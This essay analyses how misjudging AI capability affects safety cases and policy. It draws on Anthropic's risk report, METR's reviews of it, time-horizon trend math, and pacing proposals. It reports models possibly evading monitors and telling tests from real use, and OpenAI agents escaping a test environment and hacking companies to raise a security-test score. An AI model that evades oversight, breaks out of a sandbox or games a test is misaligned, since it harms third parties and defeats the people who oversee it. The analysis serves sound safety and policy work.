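Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a safety case about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

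In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

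Their agreement therefore depends heavily on not having underrated the models. Suppose a company puts the chance that a model could do serious harm at 5%, and the chance that its monitors would miss an attempt at 10%. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%. If the correct figures are 24% and 40%, the result is 9.6%, about 19 times as high. Even that may be too low, because multiplying assumes the two chances are independent, and a model able to do serious harm may also be better at avoiding monitors.

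Anthropic's search for its security incidents is a small example of relying too much on a safeguard. The company used AI agents to find the records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed only while gathering records to share with METR.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, because the scores are too close to the maximum. In November, after a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models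 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

### Practices that reduce both errors

Testers can make their results much easier to interpret by recording how hard they tried. When a model fails, they should report which tools it had, how many attempts it made and how much computation it used. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computation instead of at a single amount. If the score is still rising at the largest amount tested, testers haven't found the model's limit. Scores at small amounts also indicate what an attacker with little money could do.

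Testers should agree on what level of ability counts as dangerous while they are designing the test, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends. Otherwise, after seeing the score, a company that wants to release the model can decide the threshold was too low, or a critic can decide it was too high.

Because a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends leaving a safety margin. Past experiments can help set the margin's size. If better tools have often raised scores by 15 points, a model that scores 10 points below the threshold isn't clearly safe. But a margin protects only against underrating. If models that score well on written tests don't help people in practice, a wider margin will produce more false alarms, so testers also need trials like the one by Hong and colleagues.

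A single bad test matters less when evaluators combine different kinds of evidence. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) considered scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and ran a few tests of its own. Much of this information came from Anthropic, so it was less independent than the number of benchmarks might suggest.

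Finally, before running a test, testers can write down the score they expect and how much they expect better elicitation to raise it. Hong and colleagues could tell that experts had overestimated AI's help in the laboratory only because somebody had recorded the experts' forecasts. Starace's written prediction about capable models was wrong in the other direction, since it would have led testers to put too little effort into eliciting the models' abilities. If a group's models regularly score higher than it predicted, the group is probably underrating them and can raise its next estimates.

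## How misjudging ability distorts the timing of policy

A company that underrates a new model can test it again the next day. A government usually needs months or years to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it, so if it starts late because it underrated AI, it can't easily catch up. A government that overrates AI may pass an unnecessary law that is hard to repeal.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

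Policymakers can't resolve the dilemma by assuming that AI is better, or worse, than tests suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. But models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

### From underrating to delay

Observers who underrate an AI system will be late to recognise that it has become dangerous, and a simple model can estimate how late. Suppose the system's ability doubles every *d* months, and observers credit it with only 1/*k* of the ability it has. By the time they think it has reached a dangerous level, its ability will be *k* times that level. Growing by a factor of *k* takes log₂(*k*) doublings, so they will be *d* × log₂(*k*) months late. For example, if ability doubles every four months and they underrate it by a factor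 of four, they will be two doublings, or eight months, late.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a latest doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

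The table shows the delay in months for three doubling times.

| Ability doubles every | Underrated by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 4 | By a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (the whole record to January 2026) | 6.5 | 13 | 21.6 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 13.3 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 12 |

Faster progress shortens the delay in recognising a danger, but ability also grows more while a government prepares its response. Suppose a government that underrates AI by a factor of four needs another 12 months to act once it has recognised a danger. When it acts, ability will be about 14 times the dangerous level if ability doubles every 6.5 months, and about 40 times if it doubles every 3.6 months.

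The delay caused by old evidence is even easier to calculate. The medical studies that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined this spring used models that were about 18 months old on average. Someone who thinks those models represent current AI is about 18 months behind, whatever the doubling time.

The formula also works for overrating. If ability doubles every four months, someone who overestimates a system's ability by a factor of four will expect a danger eight months too early. But if progress stops before systems become capable enough to pose the danger, it will never arrive.

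### Where the formula breaks down

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

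Estimates of the time horizon are also less certain than estimates of its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the estimated date at which AI reaches a given horizon by more than four months in either direction.

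The time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. Agents do worse on messier work. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

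The gap may be very large for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with horizons that others had estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Even if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a forecast of that kind of work based on the benchmark figures would place each level of ability about a year and a half too early. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon had grown more slowly, which would make the error larger.

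The formula is least useful when harm depends on how many people adopt AI. Even if a system could do half the work of an insurance office, nobody there will lose their job until the office buys it, connects it to its records and trusts it with claims. But a single skilled criminal group can do serious damage with a hacking system without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. So underrating AI by a factor of four might have little effect on employment policy but make computer security measures dangerously late.

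### The Lighthill report

In a famous case of a low estimate of AI affecting policy, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill in 1972 to assess the field. His 1973 report said that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He thought well of work on practical automation and on the brain, but not of attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. One of his main arguments was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively.

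According to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1983, worried by an ambitious Japanese computing project, it launched the Alvey Programme, which included new money for AI.

People still argue about whether Lighthill was fair. He was right that researchers had promised too much and that the number of possibilities programs had to search was a serious obstacle. But John McCarthy complained that Lighthill's categories left no room for studying intelligence in its own right, which was what AI researchers were trying to do. And Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh soon had a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, which was impressive for 1973 but far from useful factory work.

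Even if Lighthill rated the programs of his day correctly, his rating didn't settle how much funding they deserved. Governments fund research for what it may lead to, so a field can be weak now and still worth supporting. The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that Lighthill's verdict reflected his lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and that the council had steered him before he began. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when funders accept a deflationary judgement than of bias in the judgement itself.

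### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after raising high expectations, and many users were disappointed. Two days later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people who feared a rapid take-off had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

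METR's measurements looked much less disappointing. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

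GPT-5 was therefore reasonable evidence against a take-off in 2025, but not against steady doubling, which soon produced much longer horizons. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software were much too conservative. By November, the horizon was about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon had doubled about four times in the 15 months since GPT-5, though METR changed its set of tasks during that time.

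Sacks was right that no company had left its rivals far behind, and this was still true in December 2026. His argument against self-improvement now looks weaker. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that AI abilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Naam finds AI far behind the same scenario, but both may be right, because Mowshowitz compares the speed of research and Naam compares the length of tasks that AI can do inside companies.

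It is hard to show that the reaction to GPT-5 changed any policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Sacks had championed the order, but he had opposed such laws before GPT-5 came out. By the following summer, the administration was treating new models as potentially dangerous. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the administration had Anthropic restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it.

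### Scanners that missed a knife

Overrating AI can lead to harmful decisions too. In 2022 the school district of Utica, New York, spent about $3.7 million on scanners from Evolv, which advertised them as using AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. That October, a student carried a knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. The district later bought metal detectors for the school.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about what its AI security scanners could detect. Evolv agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The scanners didn't use language models, and one case doesn't show how often officials overrate AI. But the buyers paid for protection they didn't get, and a trial with hidden knives would probably have exposed the problem before any student was at risk.

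### Who gains from a high estimate

People who worry about underrating AI argue that it makes governments act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now produces most of the software written at major AI companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz adds that companies and governments need to prepare for cooperation before they are sure they will need it, because if they wait, they may have to use much worse methods.

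Bender, Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the more urgent danger is exaggeration, which helps companies attract money and influence. In a 2023 statement, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper said that talk of powerful future AI distracts from harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Bender and Hanna apply the argument to this year's politics in the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They complain that after voters rejected AI boosters and new data centres in November, leading Democrats moved closer to the industry and to "AI safety" campaigners.

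The claim about attention is partly testable. In experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people worry more about those risks but no less about present harms. Legislators have limited time, though, so a hearing on superintelligence could still displace one on working conditions. But if the abilities are real, neglecting them won't protect workers either.

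### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, makes a different case for restraint. They accept that AI may become very capable, but they think its effects will take decades, as electricity's did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, because people decide what it may control.

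They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Measures include protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports and strengthening the defences of important computer systems. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and make everyone more vulnerable if one of those companies failed.

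Their argument is strong for hospitals, courts and offices, where adoption is slow and people can refuse a system that doesn't work. It is weaker for anyone who can use AI without permission. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to improve their score on a security test. This happened without anyone having to adopt the technology. AI companies can also start using AI in their own research much faster than a hospital can on a ward.

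In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with their opponents, the team behind *AI 2027*, on where they agree. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody developed a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. Both also supported transparency, audits, and more expertise in government. After METR's update this November, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models do worse on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. That is consistent with the original essay, but those tasks didn't test the separate claim that adoption will be slow.

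### Estimates of ability in the proposals of 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Someone could therefore sign the letter without believing that AI was already dangerous, as long as they thought it might become dangerous before governments had time to prepare.

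Amodei's plan of 30 November relies on a higher estimate. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the justification for slowing down is that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
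3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. Government and industry would control the pace of development at the frontier.

Someone who thinks AI is much less capable than Amodei does could still accept the first three, since testing would show who is right. The speed limit depends more on the estimate of AI's ability. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, writes that a 14-day version is already running inside Anthropic. If whoever decides which models count as "much stronger" underrates a model, the wait may never begin. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 90-day wait is enough to make up for underrating by a factor of about 1.8, but not by a factor of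 four.

Anthropic is already close to one threshold of this kind. In a document for investors, it said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is roughly that AI has doubled the fastest earlier rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already met it. But a plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, so a modest error could put the estimate on the wrong side of the twofold threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

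In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). This makes the US government's judgements even harder to check, because researchers outside government can't point out if officials set the threshold too high or use weak tests.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats could still meet resistance from the White House.

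### Measures that suit either estimate

Some measures are worthwhile whether people have overrated or underrated AI, but others make sense only if a high estimate of its ability is right.

| Measure | If people have overrated AI | If people have underrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Staff lose some time, and the results expose the mistake | Governments get an earlier warning |
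| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Regulators still learn about ordinary failures | Regulators learn of abilities that tests missed |
| Better security for hospitals and utilities | It still keeps out human attackers | It also makes attacks with AI harder |
| Tools and agreements for a future slowdown | Some effort goes to waste | Governments can act sooner |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Useful products arrive later | Testers gain time, but maybe not enough |
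| An immediate pause | People lose large benefits for little gain in safety | Everyone gains the most time, if countries comply |

The first four waste relatively little if the estimate behind them is too high. Tests and incident reports help people notice sooner that they have underrated AI, and preparation shortens the time between noticing a danger and acting on it, so a government that does only one of these can still be late.

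The last two are harder to justify without good evidence about ability. As with safeguards for a single model, the decision depends on how likely the danger is and how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology will usually reject a pause, while someone who expects it to take over its own development within a year may think a 90-day wait is far too short.

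Lawmakers can make early action less risky by having a law expire unless they renew it, so that a mistaken rule doesn't become permanent. They also need to review any threshold based on test scores much more often than they review most laws. If ability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between annual reviews.
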